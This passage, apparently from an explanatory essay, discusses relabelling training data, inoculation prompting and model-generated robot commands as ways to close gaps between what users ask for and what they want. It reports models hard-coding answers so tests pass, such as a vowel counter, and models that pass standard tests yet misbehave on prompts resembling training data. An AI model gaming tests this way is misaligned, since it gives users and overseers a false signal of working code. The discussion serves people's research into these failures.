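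If accurate labels in the training text distinguished code that handles one case from code that handles all of them, a user who thought to ask for a general solution would be more likely to get one. But a request that didn't specify a general solution would still be just as incomplete.

Relabelling can change what a model does when a prompt leaves the user's wishes unstated. After inoculation, Wichers and colleagues' model was more likely to write a general solution even when the prompt didn't ask for one. The researchers had judged in advance that users wouldn't want hard-coded answers, and they wrote this into the training prompts. The improvement came from that judgement, which the recorded answers didn't contain.

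### Would better descriptions be enough?

Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, argue that richer labels can make robots easier to control. They point out that a vision-language model's good plan is useless if the robot can't follow the commands in it. They compare their work with recaptioning because robot recordings, like image collections, contain far more than their labels describe. Their system expanded 38,000 ordinary task labels into nearly two million commands, from "put the carrot in the pot" to individual movements and points in the camera image.

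Even they say that denser task descriptions aren't enough. No description of existing recordings can teach a robot the name of an object that never appears in them. A command to grasp whatever is at a given point in the image can still work, because the vision-language model giving the command recognises the object and the robot only has to reach the point.

In this arrangement, the person states a goal and a model turns it into detailed commands, which is prompt rewriting for robots. The robot follows the commands more closely, but the commands depend on how the model interprets the goal. If the model misread the goal, a robot that follows every command precisely would carry out the mistake. When GPT-4 rewrote people's DALL-E 3 prompts without their knowledge, their copies of a target picture got worse.

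Wichers and colleagues are more sceptical. They point out that the signals developers use to train models can misrepresent the intended task, and that correcting them can be very difficult or expensive, "especially as models approach superhuman capabilities". Their workaround, inoculation prompting, works only if the developer can name the unwanted behaviour before training. Developers can't label a model's answers as subtly wrong if nobody has noticed the errors. Dubiński and colleagues add that a model can pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data.

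This problem is more serious when people can't easily check the result. Someone who asks for a red mug and gets an orange one sees the mistake at once and can ask again, so a generator with a better vocabulary soon gives them what they want. The person who asked for a vowel counter sees a passing test and may not notice that anything is wrong. For tasks like that, a model that has a larger vocabulary and follows instructions more closely fails in fewer ways, but the remaining failures are harder to notice.
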